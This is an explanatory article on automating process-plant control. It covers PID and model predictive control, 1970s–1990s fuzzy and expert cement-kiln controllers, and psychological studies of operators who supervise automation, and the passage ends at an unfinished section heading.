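# Autonomous industrial plant control learned from operator records

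## How a process plant is controlled and where its operators' knowledge enters

A process plant, such as a refinery, a chemical works or a cement mill, turns raw material into product in a continuous flow. Automatic controllers make most of the adjustments that keep the flow steady. Operators, who run the plant in shifts from the control room or in the field, make the rest. Since the 1970s, engineers have tried to automate the operators' adjustments too, first by writing down the operators' rules and later by training controllers on plant data.

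At a highly automated synthetic-rubber plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, operators still adjusted two valves on one purification column by hand. They did this about every 15 minutes, to hold a liquid level steady while recovering as much waste heat as they could. In January 2022 a controller trained in a simulator took over the valves, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, an article sponsored by the controller's supplier, Yokogawa. Yokogawa (2023) attributes the manual work to a gap in the existing methods, which could not manage this column without the judgement of experienced staff. Describing the control system from the bottom up makes it easier to see where such gaps come from.

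### The layers, from the valves up

A distillation column separates a liquid mixture by boiling it. Vapour rises through a stack of trays while liquid runs down, and the component that boils more easily collects at the top. There a water-cooled condenser turns the vapour back into liquid, which gathers in a drum. Part of that liquid leaves as product and part returns to the column as "reflux". At the bottom, a steam-heated reboiler keeps the mixture boiling. *OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026) describes a simulated ten-tray column fed by a reactor, and is a convenient example because it lists the column's control settings and trip limits.

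The lowest layer is hardware. Sensors measure temperatures, pressures, flows and levels, and valves and pumps change them. A sticking valve or a drifting sensor causes errors in every layer above.

Next come the control loops. In the terms of NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), a controller compares a measurement with a setpoint, the target value, and sends a correction to an actuator such as a valve. The simulated column has five loops:

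| What the loop holds | What it moves | Permitted setpoints | Settling time after a setpoint change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-tray temperature | Reflux | 52–67 °C | 10.5 min |
| Bottom temperature | Steam to the reboiler | 72–92 °C | 15.5 min |
| Column pressure | Cooling water to the condenser | 0.90–1.12 bar | 8.5 min |
| Liquid in the reflux drum | Product drawn from the top | 16–40 kmol | 8 min |
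| Liquid in the reboiler | Product drawn from the bottom | 18–46 kmol | 14 min |

Each loop uses a version of the PID controller, the standard feedback controller in industry. Its output is *u* = *b* + *K·e* + *I*, where *b* is the valve's usual position, *e* the present error, *K* the gain and *I* a running total of past errors. A full PID controller also has a term for how fast the error is changing, which this column's loops omit. Suppose the column pressure is 0.02 bar too high. The gain on that loop is 4.5 per bar, so the cooling-water valve immediately opens by a further 9 percentage points. The running total then adds about 0.75 of a percentage point every minute until the error is gone, so the pressure settles at its setpoint rather than just near it. When Vyas and Mercangöz made the cooling water 3 °C warmer, the valve went from about 60 to 69 percent open and the pressure never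 deviated by more than 0.011 bar.

The same PID loop cannot hold the pressure if the condenser loses four-fifths of its effectiveness. The loop opens the valve all the way, but a fully open valve now gives only about a third of the former cooling, so vapour accumulates and the pressure climbs. A false measurement does more harm, because the loop then acts in the wrong direction. The reactor upstream has a pressure setpoint of 3.0 bar. If its sensor reads 1.2 bar too low, the loop closes the vent to bring the reading back up to 3.0 bar, which drives the true pressure towards 4.2 bar.

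PID control also has limits when a plant is working normally. Its theory assumes that the plant responds in proportion to each correction, and it can enforce a maximum temperature only indirectly, through careful tuning, as *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* (2025) points out.

A distributed control system (DCS) is the computer system that runs all these loops and the operators' displays and alarms. It spreads the work over many field controllers, so that a fault in one leaves the others running. HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, warns that identical backup processors are extremely vulnerable to failing together, which limits the protection they add. In an upset, the DCS raises alarms. The simulated plant has 22, most of them set to sound before a measurement reaches a dangerous limit. An alarm shows only that a measurement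 has crossed a threshold, so the operators have to work out the cause and the remedy.

Many plants run model predictive control (MPC), the most common form of advanced process control, above their PID loops. MPC uses a model of the process to plan several moves ahead. A common version chooses the sequence of moves that, within stated limits, minimises Σ(*y* − *r*)² + λΣ(Δ*u*)², where *y* is the predicted measurement, *r* its target, Δ*u* the size of each move and λ the weight on the second term. The controller carries out only the first move, takes fresh measurements and solves the problem again. *Machine Learning for Process Control of (Bio)Chemical Processes* (2023) describes the usual arrangement, in which MPC calculates the inputs and the PID layer applies them within seconds.

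On the column, MPC can control the top and bottom temperatures together and limit its moves before the condenser runs out of capacity. *Comparing Model-based Control Strategies for a Quadruple Tank System* (2025) lists this anticipation among MPC's main advantages over PID, but notes that the plant may settle away from its setpoint when the model does not match it. After a condenser fault the mismatch is large, because the model is still based on a working condenser. *Bounded Supervisory Autonomy With Large Reasoning Models for Abnormal Situation Management* (2026) also reports that, in routine operation, composition analysers are frequently out of service or advanced loops are left in manual.

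The operator is the next layer of control. *Fuzzy Supervisory Control* (Jantzen, 1998) describes the operator's normal job as coordinating the setpoints of the loops. During a fault, the operator has more to do. If the reflux pump stops, the temperature loop can keep calling for more reflux, but none will flow until somebody starts the standby pump. Vyas and Mercangöz note that operators typically have to choose such a remedy, because neither the loops nor the shutdown system will. For planning, HSE assumes that an operator in a well-designed system fails to take the correct action one time in ten, and that exceptional care with alarms and training may at best reduce this to one in a hundred.

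The safety instrumented system has its own sensors, logic and valves, separate from those used for control. It shuts equipment down when a measurement crosses a limit, whatever the controller or the operator is doing. At 1.35 bar the simulated column trips, meaning that the system stops the feed and the steam and opens the cooling water fully. In the reactor with the false sensor, a separate measurement triggers the first trip at 4.0 bar, before the control loop, acting on the false reading, can raise the pressure to 4.2 bar. Independence is essential, and HSE asks for it in sensors, power supplies and even maintenance procedures. The protection still depends on hardware, and HSE says actuators are frequently the most unreliable part of a trip. A jammed vent, for example, will not open on command. A trip protects the plant by stopping production, but it does not identify the fault, which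 the operators still have to find.

A learned controller chooses its actions using a model or policy fitted to data or simulation. It normally works at the level of MPC or the operator, moving setpoints or valves, and leaves the safety system unchanged. Where it runs has been changing. PTQ's *Refining India 2025* (2025), a trade publication, describes Yokogawa's learned controller as running on a separate station that exchanges data with the DCS. Yokogawa's *「AI制御」に対応し「AI推定」機能を搭載した「CENTUM R7.02」を開発・発売* (2026) announces a DCS with AI functions built in as standard, on sale since 19 November 2026. According to Le Fil IA's *L'IA de conduite de Yokogawa devient une fonction standard de CENTUM* (2026), a summary written by AI agents whose details may be wrong, the learned block in that version runs in the same field controller as the PID loops, and operators watch it from their usual screens.

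### What experienced operators add

*A Fuzzy Logic Control application to the Cement Industry* (Sellitto, Balugani and colleagues, 2018) describes an expert operator's knowledge as a mental store of possible actions and their expected consequences, built up over years of manual control. On a distillation column, much of this knowledge is about how long the process takes to respond. The bottom temperature takes a quarter of an hour to settle after a change, so a newcomer who sees no result after five minutes adds more steam and then has to take it all out.

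Much of the rest of what operators know concerns side effects. More reflux cools the top of the column, but the extra liquid runs down and cools the bottom too. The bottom loop then adds steam, which makes more vapour, and the added load on the condenser raises the pressure. In this way, five loops that each work well alone can keep disturbing one another. An operator who has seen this happen will change one setpoint, leave the others alone, and wait.

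Other knowledge comes from outside the control room. A pump that is drawing in vapour rattles, a leaking flange hisses or smells, and a pipe that should be hot may feel cold. Sensors detect few of these signs, so most are missing from the operating record, which is the stored history of a plant's measurements, setpoints, valve positions and operator actions.

Operators also learn which instruments to distrust. HSE gives the example of a level gauge that measures back pressure, so its reading shifts when the liquid warms and becomes less dense, even if the level stays the same. A sensor on a stirrer's shaft still shows normal speed after the blades have fallen off. An experienced operator checks such a reading against a neighbouring one before acting on it.

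A good process model represents delays and side effects, so MPC can capture a fair part of this expertise. But a controller can use the rattle and the distrusted gauge only if somebody installs a sensor or writes a rule.

### Four routes from experience to controller

Engineers have used four routes to get operators' experience into a machine, and the phrase "learned from operators" blurs them.

The oldest way is to take rules from manuals and interviews, which captures what operators can put into words. The first cement-kiln controllers took their rules from a textbook for kiln operators. Written instructions make poor programs as they stand; Jantzen, who worked from the shutdown manual of an experimental distillation column, complains that operators can misread them, especially on timing. A fuzzy controller makes them usable by giving words such as "high" a graded meaning. One of his sample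 rules sets a medium flow when the temperature is high and the pressure is OK, and another sets a small flow when both are OK. If the temperature counts as 0.7 "high" and 0.3 "OK", both rules apply in part, and the flow comes out between small and medium, nearer to medium. Sellitto and colleagues report that a fuzzy controller for coal grinding at one cement plant raised productivity by 3 percent and cut energy use by 5 percent, but they warn against generalising from this case.

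Imitation learning doesn't require operators to put their knowledge into words. Engineers take pairs of situation *s* and logged action *a* from the operating record and fit a function π so that π(*s*) comes as close as possible to *a*. The function is fitted to whatever the operators did, good or bad, so if the night shift habitually overcorrects, the controller will overcorrect in situations typical of that shift. If an operator closed a valve because of a noise heard in the plant, the data contain the action but not its cause.

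A third possibility is to fit a model to the operating record and then optimise over it. The model predicts what the plant will do after a given action, and a search picks the action with the best predicted result. Engineers define what counts as best, such as the lowest energy use. The operators' past actions serve as experiments that show, for example, what happens when the steam goes up, so it matters little whether raising it was wise. Such a controller is attractive because it can find settings that no operator has tried, but using those settings is dangerous because the model has the least data about them.

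Engineers can instead build a simulator, tune it on plant data and let the controller practise inside it. This is usually reinforcement learning, in which the controller tries actions, receives scores and learns to prefer the actions that earn the highest total over time. Operators contribute mostly outside the training itself. At Yokkaichi, according to Control Global, engineers checked the trained controller against plant data and their own process knowledge, and trained it further when its behaviour was hard to explain. It then ran for six months in advisory mode, in which it recommended settings and operators typed the ones they accepted into the DCS by hand. It got direct control only after that, with no person approving each action.

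A controller can be built from the rules operators say they follow or by imitating the actions in their records. The best-known learned controllers use neither method. Google's data-centre cooling controller optimises over a model fitted to operating records, and the Yokkaichi controller was trained in a simulator. Neither copies an experienced operator's judgement, so neither can be assumed to respond to a faulty gauge as that operator would.

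### Three questions and how to test them

Here, operators still understand a plant run by such a controller if, using only the ordinary displays, they can predict the direction and rough size of the controller's next move, and can take over by hand and keep the plant within limits. Both abilities can be tested on a training simulator. A trainer can stop a recorded shift at random moments, ask the operator for the next move and compare the answer with what the controller did. The trainer can then switch the controller off and see how long the operator keeps the column in range. Operators' confidence is separate from their understanding. The ENEOS manager quoted by Control Global said that the long review "helped operators understand and trust the model", which may well be true, but the article gives no measurement of either.

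An anomaly is a condition that engineers did not design or train the controller to handle, such as failed equipment, a false sensor reading or an unusual feed. Engineers can test the controller's response by injecting a fixed list of faults and recording, for each, whether it helps, does nothing, makes matters worse or hands over in time for a person to act.

Vyas and Mercangöz ran a test of this type on their simulated plant, with large language models in the operator's role. Without any intervention, 18 of 20 fault scenarios ended in a plant stop. With a layer that checked each proposed action, three of the four language models reduced that to between 5 and 8. The weakest model had 13 stops with no check, 7 when fixed rules did the checking, and 15 when a language model did, so a safeguard can increase the number of stops. In four scenarios with a failed condenser, an offline search found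 no single permitted action that would have prevented a stop. A fair score therefore needs to account for the best achievable result as well as the result without intervention. The simulation also needs to keep running while a model chooses an action, whereas in these trials it was paused.

The last question is who can diagnose the controller. When the column pressure drifts, the cause may be the condenser, the pressure sensor or the controller itself. Diagnosis means identifying which one is at fault and then finding the defect. A site can test this by introducing a known defect into the controller, such as a biased input, an outdated model or a wrong limit, without telling the staff there. It can then record who finds the defect, how long that takes, and whether they needed the vendor's software or staff. A site engineer can check a PID loop with the arithmetic above, in which an error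 of 0.02 bar and a gain of 4.5 move the valve 9 points. No equivalent calculation exists for a neural network, so the engineer may have to call the vendor even with every weight on file.

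## Kiln controllers built from operators' rules, 1970s to 1992

The first large industrial controllers built from operators' rules ran cement kilns. A rotary kiln is a slightly tilted steel tube lined with firebrick. *Fuzzy Set Theory—and Its Applications* (Zimmermann, 2001) describes one 130 metres long and 5 metres wide that turns about once a minute. A mixture of limestone, clay, sand and iron ore enters at the upper end, which the industry calls the back end, and takes about three and a quarter hours to travel down to the burner. A fan draws the hot gas the opposite way. In the burning zone, near the flame, the material reaches 1,250 to 1,450 °C, and lime combines with the other ingredients to form clinker, the hard granules that a mill later grinds into cement.

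### Why models failed and what operators watched

Engineers tried to control kilns with mathematical models as soon as process computers appeared in the mid-1960s. *Method of controlling a rotary kiln during start-up* (Ostergaard and Gadeberg, 1990) calls the results disappointing and says no such system reached the market. The document is a patent for F. L. Smidth, the Danish kiln maker whose own controller took a different approach, but independent researchers agree. *Intelligent control system of an industrial lime kiln process* (Järvensivu, Saari and Jämsä-Jounela, 2001) reports that physical models gave useful simulations of kilns, but very few were used to control a real kiln, mainly because nobody could make them accurate enough.

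UNIDO's *Kiln Control* (1980), a paper that an F. L. Smidth engineer presented at a United Nations seminar in Beijing, explains why kilns are difficult to control. One reason is that heat transfer is hard to describe mathematically in the zones of a long kiln where the material dries and gives off its carbon dioxide, and heat transfer there strongly affects the kiln's behavior.

Measurement was at least as serious a problem. Dust in the hot air varied so much that radiation pyrometers, which measure temperature from a distance, rarely gave a usable reading of the burning zone. A thermocouple on the burner pipe took 10 to 20 minutes to respond, and heat from nearby clinker distorted its reading. Gas analysers were accurate, but conditions at the kiln inlet made sampling difficult.

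The clinker showed whether the burning zone had been hot enough, but only after a substantial delay. Plants commonly weighed a litre of screened clinker every hour, because well-burnt clinker is denser. They also measured free lime, or uncombined calcium oxide, which is high when the kiln runs too cool. Both tests could mislead. In kilns where a lot of dust circulates, the granules may be clumps of fine particles that weigh little even when the kiln is too hot. At a plant that aims for very low free lime, 0.3 to 0.5 percent, the figure rises if the kiln cools but barely falls if it overheats.

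Operators combined several imperfect signs. They watched the clinker, from the burner platform or on a television screen, to see whether it slid in jerks like a solid cake or turned over steadily. They also followed the torque on the kiln's drive motor, which rises when the burning zone gets hotter and the charge lies at a steeper angle. The trend in torque was more informative than its value. Some plants in Japan and the United States had fitted nitrogen-oxide analysers to the stack at the request of health authorities, and their operators found that the curve showed changes in the burning zone very quickly. To correct the kiln, an operator either changed its speed, with the feed following automatically, or kept the speed constant and changed the fuel and the draught. Operators based this choice partly on exact figures and partly on vague impressions.

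Acting on late information requires prediction. In *A Study of Cognitive Skills in Complex Systems*, Umbers (1976) studied this by asking control-room engineers at gas and electricity grids to think aloud. Predicting and deciding took up 88 percent of the gas controllers' goal-directed activity, against 32 percent for the electricity controllers. Beginners on a gas simulator could not use predictive information effectively even after he doubled the number of trials. Umbers later worked on cement kilns with a colleague, King, and Zimmermann draws on their description of the process. A kiln plausibly demands as much prediction as the grids, since it takes hours to process its feed. The kiln controller in Zimmermann's account uses a much simpler substitute, calculating how far each measurement is from its target and how fast that error is changing.

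### From a textbook to a computer program

Peray and Waddell had already put much of the operators' judgement into a table in their 1972 textbook, *The Rotary Cement Kiln*. The operator classes the burning-zone temperature, the oxygen in the exhaust gas and the back-end temperature as low, OK or high, which makes 27 combinations, and then looks up what to do. Jantzen reprints five of these cases. Three of them are:

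| Case | Burning zone | Oxygen | Back end | Action | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | OK | Low | Low | Speed up the exhaust fan, then add fuel | The fan warms the back end and brings in oxygen for the extra fuel, which keeps the burning zone hot |
| 12 | OK | Low | High | Cut the fuel, then slow the fan | Less fuel leaves more oxygen; the slower fan cools the back end and keeps heat in the burning zone |
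| 14 | OK | OK | OK | None | |

Case 14 has a warning attached: "do not get overconfident, and keep all conditions under close observation."

If a computer used this table with a sharp boundary between "low" and "OK", a slight change in a reading near that boundary would make it jump from one action to another. In the early 1970s, Lotfi Zadeh, who founded fuzzy logic, suggested giving the terms in control rules graded meanings.

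Mamdani and Assilian tried the idea on a small steam engine. They wanted to study how a person could interact with a controller that learns. Learning from a human operator was difficult, partly because the teaching was imperfect, but the operator taught well in ordinary language. *An Experiment in Linguistic Synthesis with a Fuzzy Logic Controller* (Mamdani and Assilian, 1999, a reprint of their 1975 paper) reports that the operator's stated rules worked "far better than expected" without any learning. For about 15 years after the 1975 paper, most builders of such controllers interviewed operators and wrote rules.

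Industry picked up the method quickly. A paper at a 1976 *Workshop on Discrete Systems and Fuzzy Reasoning* covered a sinter plant, which prepares iron ore for the blast furnace. *Fuzzy Logic in Control Systems* (Lee, 1990) dates Jens-Jørgen Østergaard's work on a heat exchanger and a cement kiln to 1977. At F. L. Smidth, Østergaard and Lauritz Peter Holmblad combined Mamdani's approach with Peray and Waddell's rules of thumb. Järvensivu and colleagues date the first trial at a cement plant to 1978, and F. L. Smidth offered the system for sale from 1980. A year later, a United Nations adviser was teaching it to engineers in China. UNIDO's *The cement industry and possibilities for the application of automatic control* (1981) describes it as a way to simulate an operator who runs the kiln by "a series of qualitative statements".

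### One fuel correction, worked in full

The Beijing paper describes a simplified controller with two inputs, free lime and the torque trend. The computer reads both every ten seconds and evaluates the situation every ten minutes. At longer intervals it evaluates the trends and, if necessary, corrects the fuel. Each input has three levels, which gives nine situations, each with its own rule. A "large" change in fuel is 300 litres an hour and a "small" one is 150.

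In the example, free lime is 1.1 percent. That counts as "high" to degree 0.85 and as "OK" to 0.07, and not at all as "low". The torque is falling slightly, so it counts as "constant" to 0.75 and "dropping" to 0.08. Each rule applies to the lesser of its two degrees, because both of its conditions have to hold. The computer multiplies that degree by the rule's fuel change:

| Free lime | Torque | Lesser degree | Rule's fuel change (l/h) | Contribution (l/h) |
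|---|---|---|---|---|
| High (0.85) | Increasing (0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| High (0.85) | Constant (0.75) | 0.75 | +150 | +113 |
| High (0.85) | Dropping (0.08) | 0.08 | +300 | +24 |
| OK (0.07) | Increasing (0) | 0 | −150 | 0 |
| OK (0.07) | Constant (0.75) | 0.07 | 0 | 0 |
| OK (0.07) | Dropping (0.08) | 0.07 | +150 | +11 |
| Low (0) | Increasing (0) | 0 | −300 | 0 |
| Low (0) | Constant (0.75) | 0 | −150 | 0 |
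| Low (0) | Dropping (0.08) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The total is 148 litres an hour more fuel, or 147 without the rounding, and the computer adjusts the draught to match.

The rules make sense to anyone who knows kilns. High free lime means the clinker is underburnt, and steady torque means the kiln will not soon warm up by itself, so it needs more fuel. If the torque were rising, the kiln would already be getting hotter, and the rule in the first row would leave the fuel unchanged.

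An operator who thinks 148 litres is too much can say which part of the calculation is wrong. The largest term, +113, comes from the second row. Perhaps 1.1 percent is not really "high" at this plant. Lowering its degree from 0.85 to 0.80 would change nothing, because the torque's 0.75 would still be the smaller number, but lowering it to 0.50 would cut the term to +75. Perhaps the kiln responds strongly to fuel and a small change should be 100 litres, which would also cut the term to +75. The +24 and +11 terms both depend on the torque having started to drop. If the operator attributes the drop to a disturbance in the reading, both terms disappear and the correction falls to 113 litres or slightly more. The operator can do all this by hand in a few minutes, given the nine rules and the curves that convert readings into degrees.

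The method that Holmblad and Østergaard published in 1982 was harder to check. Their teaching example, which Ostergaard and Gadeberg reproduce in the patent, adjusts the coal feed according to the oxygen in the gas. At 1.21 percent, oxygen is "low" to degree 0.42 and "OK" to degree 0.99. The rule for "low" calls for a medium cut in coal, and the rule for "OK" calls for no change. The program treats each action as an area on a graph, shrinks it to the degree that the rule applies, and merges the areas, rather than adding up contributions. It then finds the point that divides the merged area in half, which here means cutting the coal by 0.105 tonnes an hour. An operator can see which rules applied and that a cut is reasonable, but won't work out the 0.105 by hand during a shift or be able to say how much of it each rule contributed.

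### More rules and conflicting goals

Two inputs are too few to run a real kiln, and each new input multiplies the number of combinations. In 1976, after long discussions with operators, a designer named Jensen wrote 75 rules. According to Zimmermann, they used five levels for the torque, five for its trend and three for the gas temperature in the smoke chamber at the back end, so there was one rule for each possible combination. A fourth input with three levels would have raised the total to 225.

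In 1977 Østergaard cut this down to 13 conditions by leaving out some of the combinations and taking earlier torque trends into account. Each condition then needed three rules to decide whether to change the oxygen setpoint or the air flow, which made 39 rules in total. An engineer can read them all in one sitting, but somebody had to decide which combinations did not matter, and a reader who checks the rules one by one won't easily notice a missing case.

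Mistakes in written rules are easier to find than missing rules. Zimmermann lists the cause-and-effect statements behind one early kiln controller, and according to one of them, the oxygen in the exhaust gas falls when the air flow increases. Peray and Waddell's case 10 depends on the opposite effect, since the operator speeds up the fan to raise the oxygen. An experienced operator would probably catch this mistake on first reading.

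Longer rule sets also led to conflicts, because the rules served different goals. Jantzen lists the goals for a kiln as stable operation, good clinker, high production, complete combustion and low fuel consumption. More feed raises production but takes heat from the burning zone, which can spoil the clinker. F. L. Smidth's second-generation controller, Fuzzy II, handled these conflicts by ranking the goals and giving each its own block of rules.

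For each goal, the controller calculates a deviation *e* between −1 and 1, where 0 means that the kiln has met the goal, and a weight *w* = 1 − |*e*|. It multiplies the actions for each goal by the weights of all higher-ranked goals. Suppose stability ranks first with a deviation of 0.6, quality second with 0.5 and production third. The first two weights are 0.4 and 0.5. If the production rules specify 5 more tonnes of feed an hour, the controller adds 5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 1 tonne. Once the kiln meets its stability and quality goals, the controller adds the full 5 tonnes. Sensible operators do much the same when they wait for the kiln to settle before trying to raise output.

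Each step is still simple arithmetic, but there is much more of it. To explain why the feed rose by only one tonne, an operator needs the deviations for stability and quality, and the state indices behind such deviations typically combine several measurements. The controller also acts more often when a deviation is large. Each goal has separate settings for the size of its actions, the scaling of its inputs and its timing. Jantzen notes that designers could fill a block with a PID loop, a neural network or a mathematical model instead of written rules.

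### LINKman and the measured results

In Britain the cement company Blue Circle began work on its own expert system for kilns, a program that applies written rules to make a specialist's decisions. Taunton (1986) reported in *Expert systems go on‐line at Blue Circle* that the product, LINKman, could pay for itself in as little as six months. Grist (1991) reported in *The practical application of rule and knowledge based system techniques* that it was running in 23 plants. Haspel (1992) put the number at 42 in *ABB‐LINKMAN CLASSIC CONTROLS CEMENT KILN LIKE AN EXPERT*, by which time LINKman belonged to the engineering group ABB.

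One of its Indonesian customers, PT Semen Cibinong, near Jakarta, had two kilns that each made 2,000 tonnes a day. It had recently converted them from oil and gas to coal, which made them harder to control. LINKman measured nitrogen oxides, carbon monoxide, oxygen, one preheater temperature and the power needed to turn the kiln. It adjusted the feed, speed, fuel and fan, aiming to copy the best operating practice. *Pollution and waste reduction by improved process control*, a UN Environment Programme case study, reports 9 percent more capacity, 3 percent less fuel and 40 percent less off-specification material. The system cost $375,000 and saved about $350,000 a year in fuel and power. Those savings alone would take nearly 13 months to cover the cost, so the stated payback of under a year must also count the extra or better clinker.

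The fuel saving matches an earlier result from F. L. Smidth's controller in Oregon, which started work in spring 1982 on a 1,500-tonne-a-day kiln at Durkee. *Automatic Kiln Control at Oregon Portland Cement Company's Durkee Plant* (Sheridan and Skjøth, 1984) reports a fuel saving of about 3 to 4 percent after six months, and signs that the kiln might need up to 50 percent less new brick. Sheridan and Skjøth stress that their experience was limited, and six months is a short time to judge how long a brick lining will last.

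It is hard to know how much of this gain came from the rules. Both controllers relied on analysers for nitrogen oxides, and according to the Cibinong case study, a reliable, sensitive analyser made the system possible. Operators with the same analyser might have achieved part of the gain without automation. Cibinong had also changed fuel, so the controller may have been compared with a crew still getting used to coal.

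In 1980, F. L. Smidth's engineer at the Beijing seminar said that the company's computer was "certainly not any better" at running a kiln than an experienced operator, and that its benefit was to take over much of the dull routine. This is compatible with a fuel saving of 3 or 4 percent, because a plant's operators differ in skill and in how they like to run the kiln, and a controller that only equals a good operator will do better than the average of all the shifts. Sheridan and Skjøth mention this benefit at Durkee, where decisions became more consistent and depended less on each operator's philosophy.

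Part of the problem could also be solved without rules or a kiln model. In a precalciner kiln, a separate burner heats the material before it enters the tube, and an ordinary PID loop adjusts that burner based on the gas temperature. According to UNIDO, the material then arrives in such a uniform state that the kiln needs almost no correction.

### Who could change the rules, and who handled the upsets

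Operators could help write these controllers, which some engineers saw as a major advantage. *Fuzzy Logic*, a paper on mineral processing, says that operators accept such a controller significantly more readily because they help to formulate it. However, the paper tested its controller on a simulated crushing plant, so it offers no direct evidence about operators. Jantzen, drawing on experience in the industry, says more cautiously that technically good projects may fail if the controller's future users have not taken part throughout, and that managers have to make sure these users see it as a help and not a threat.

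The rules were much easier to read than to change. F. L. Smidth wrote them in its own programming language. A typical line is IF LOW(O2) THEN MNEG(DCOAL), where MNEG means a medium negative change. An operator could learn to follow that in an afternoon. The lines around it give the address of the oxygen reading in the plant's database, the normal value of 1.6 percent, the scale limits of 0.7 and 3.0 percent, and the largest single change in coal, 0.5 tonnes an hour. Much of the controller's behaviour depends on these numbers. Raising the 0.5 to 1.0 would double the cut in the patent's example from 0.105 tonnes to 0.21 without changing the text of any rule.

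To learn how to make such changes, engineers had to go to the supplier. In 1991 three engineers from an Indian cement institute spent eleven weeks on a course at F. L. Smidth. The company's *NCB India Training Project Final Report* (1991) shows that fuzzy kiln control was not on the original programme, and that a separate company, FLS-Automation, taught it at the visitors' request. F. L. Smidth sold fuzzy control as an add-on to its operator station, which customers could buy as a finished system or as an empty one with training. Suppliers could also be protective of their software. In 1981 the UN adviser in China had no program to show for blending raw materials, because manufacturers regarded theirs as an investment to recover. Dependence on suppliers continued after this period, when some cement makers tried neural networks and plants that changed owners had to switch off their expert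 systems, as Schmidt and Geibel report in *High-level control in cement production*.

Written rules also had gaps, which upsets exposed. When free lime is fully "OK" and the torque is fully "dropping", the nine-rule controller adds 150 litres of fuel an hour, because falling torque normally means that the kiln is cooling. But according to the Beijing paper, a fast drop may also mean that the burning zone is far too hot and in melt, in which case the extra fuel would make matters worse. The free-lime result may not reveal the mistake in time, since it comes from clinker that left the burning zone earlier. An operator looking into the kiln might recognise the melt at once.

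Torque is also misleading when the kiln loses its coating, the layer of clinker that sticks to the bricks and protects them. Operators know to ignore the torque until a new coating has settled. None of the nine rules covers this, so the operator has to notice the loss and switch the controller off. F. L. Smidth's full controller was better equipped than the nine-rule version; the one in the patent uses nine measurements, including nitric oxide, which should help to tell a melt from a cold kiln.

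The computer also took over only part of Peray and Waddell's case 14. The first half, leaving the controls alone when everything is OK, is easy to automate and appears as the fifth row of the nine-rule table, with a fuel change of 0. The second half tells the operator to stay alert for anything unusual, including things that nobody has thought of measuring. That instruction has no setpoint, so it stayed with the operator, who now had less to do while watching.

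The operator also decided when to use the controller. Jantzen describes this as choosing manual or automatic control, whichever is likely to work better at the time, and admits that it can create conflicts. Ostergaard and Gadeberg report that F. L. Smidth's controllers usually ran the kiln 85 to 90 percent of the time. If that refers to the hours when the kiln was running, operators still controlled it themselves for about two and a half to three and a half hours in an average day.

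Operators also handled every start-up during the controller's first years on the market, until the late 1980s. The controller normally took over only when production had reached 70 to 100 percent of its usual level, and it took over later if the kiln had been down longer. The patent describes start-up as a period of considerable risk to the kiln that takes a lot of the operator's attention.

Automating start-up required a different set of rules and about 50 percent more program lines. The new version could take over at 30 to 35 percent of normal load. It started with a value for the heat used per kilogram of clinker, ranging from 1,100 kilocalories after a very short stop to 1,500 after three hours or more. It then lowered this linearly to the kiln's normal value while raising the feed, speed, fuel and air together. If the torque, gases or preheater temperatures deviated from their planned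 paths, further rules adjusted the fuel, fan and speed. Operators still preheated the kiln themselves, which could take up to 30 hours after major repairs.

With the controller running nine hours out of ten, operators got less practice at the work that remained theirs. F. L. Smidth offered a simulator, the Cemulator, to train them. Operators may also learn by watching a good controller. *Expertly boosting output* (Clark, Scottini and Salina, 2005) claims this for a later ABB expert system at an Italian cement plant in Ternate. The operators there had been used to fixing the feed at its target and making drastic changes to the fuel, and the paper calls watching the system's actions "good training" for them. Employees of the supplier and the cement company wrote the paper, and their evidence of operators' confidence is that the system was on more than 95 percent of the time in its first months.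 That figure reflects confidence in the system but doesn't show how well the operators understood it.

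## Studies of operators who watch instead of control, 1970s to 2010s

Operators of an automated kiln spend most of a shift watching the controller. In the 1970s psychologists began to ask whether people who only watch a plant stay able to run it. The best-known answer comes from Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London who had earlier studied the control of steel furnaces. Her paper *Ironies of Automation* (1983) argues that automating most of an operator's job can make the rest of it harder. The five-page paper reports no new experiment, so its claims need checking against other researchers' experiments.

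### The work that remains

Bainbridge argues that designers may see the operator as unreliable and try to automate the job. They automate the parts they can specify and leave the operator whatever they could not work out how to automate. In the 1980s, kiln operators still handled start-ups, lost coatings and kilns in melt. They also had to watch the controller and take over when it failed.

Taking over requires manual skill. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly, with few actions, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct. The difference is largely in the size and timing of their actions, and Bainbridge says these refinements are especially likely to fade without practice. If the column temperature starts to swing, an operator who is out of practice will find it hard to tell whether the cause is the original fault or the last correction. Something is probably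 already wrong with a plant that needs someone to take over, so the job requires more skill than usual, even though the operator has lost some through lack of practice.

Operators also lose their knowledge of the process, because people recall best what they use often. Bainbridge says that operators acquire this knowledge only by acting on the plant and seeing what happens, so classroom teaching cannot replace practice. She reports a concern that the automated plants of the time were "riding on" the skills of former manual operators, and that later operators would never acquire those skills.

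An operator who takes over also needs to know what the plant is doing at that moment. Bainbridge could draw on her own research for this point. *Analysis of verbal protocols from a process control task* (Bainbridge, 1974) describes a steelworks where five electric furnaces shared a limited power supply. The works faced a severe penalty if it exceeded its allowance in any half-hour, but it made the most steel by using the full allowance. Each furnace had a cycle of about five hours, and some stages needed several times as much power as others.

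Experienced operators and university students ran a simulation of this job. They made only nine or ten control actions an hour, and the two groups differed little on measures of control. Bainbridge therefore asked them to think aloud, as Umbers did with grid controllers.

The recordings showed that experienced operators and beginners planned in clearly different ways. While power use was acceptable, experienced operators checked the furnaces to work out which would change stage next, and chose an action in advance if the change would cause trouble. When power use was too high, they first checked whether a coming stage change would correct it, since cutting the power to one furnace is pointless if another is about to stop drawing any. Beginners reacted to the error on the display and learned only slowly to take future events into account. Beishon likewise found that the operator of a baking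 oven kept a mental list of events and tasks reaching half an hour to an hour ahead.

Planning ahead could cause errors of its own, because an operator might miss a later change that made the planned action unnecessary and carry it out anyway. The method is also limited because people cannot report everything they think, and Bainbridge's main diagrams of the strategy come from one melting-shop manager.

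Even so, the study explains why taking over quickly is hard. Operators mostly hold predictions and intentions in mind, and these take time to form. Bainbridge notes that manual operators might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator responding to an alarm doesn't have that time. Operators at Yokkaichi had a reason to anticipate what the column would do when they adjusted the valves by hand, but they lost that reason when the controller took over the work.

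### How a control loop hides a leak

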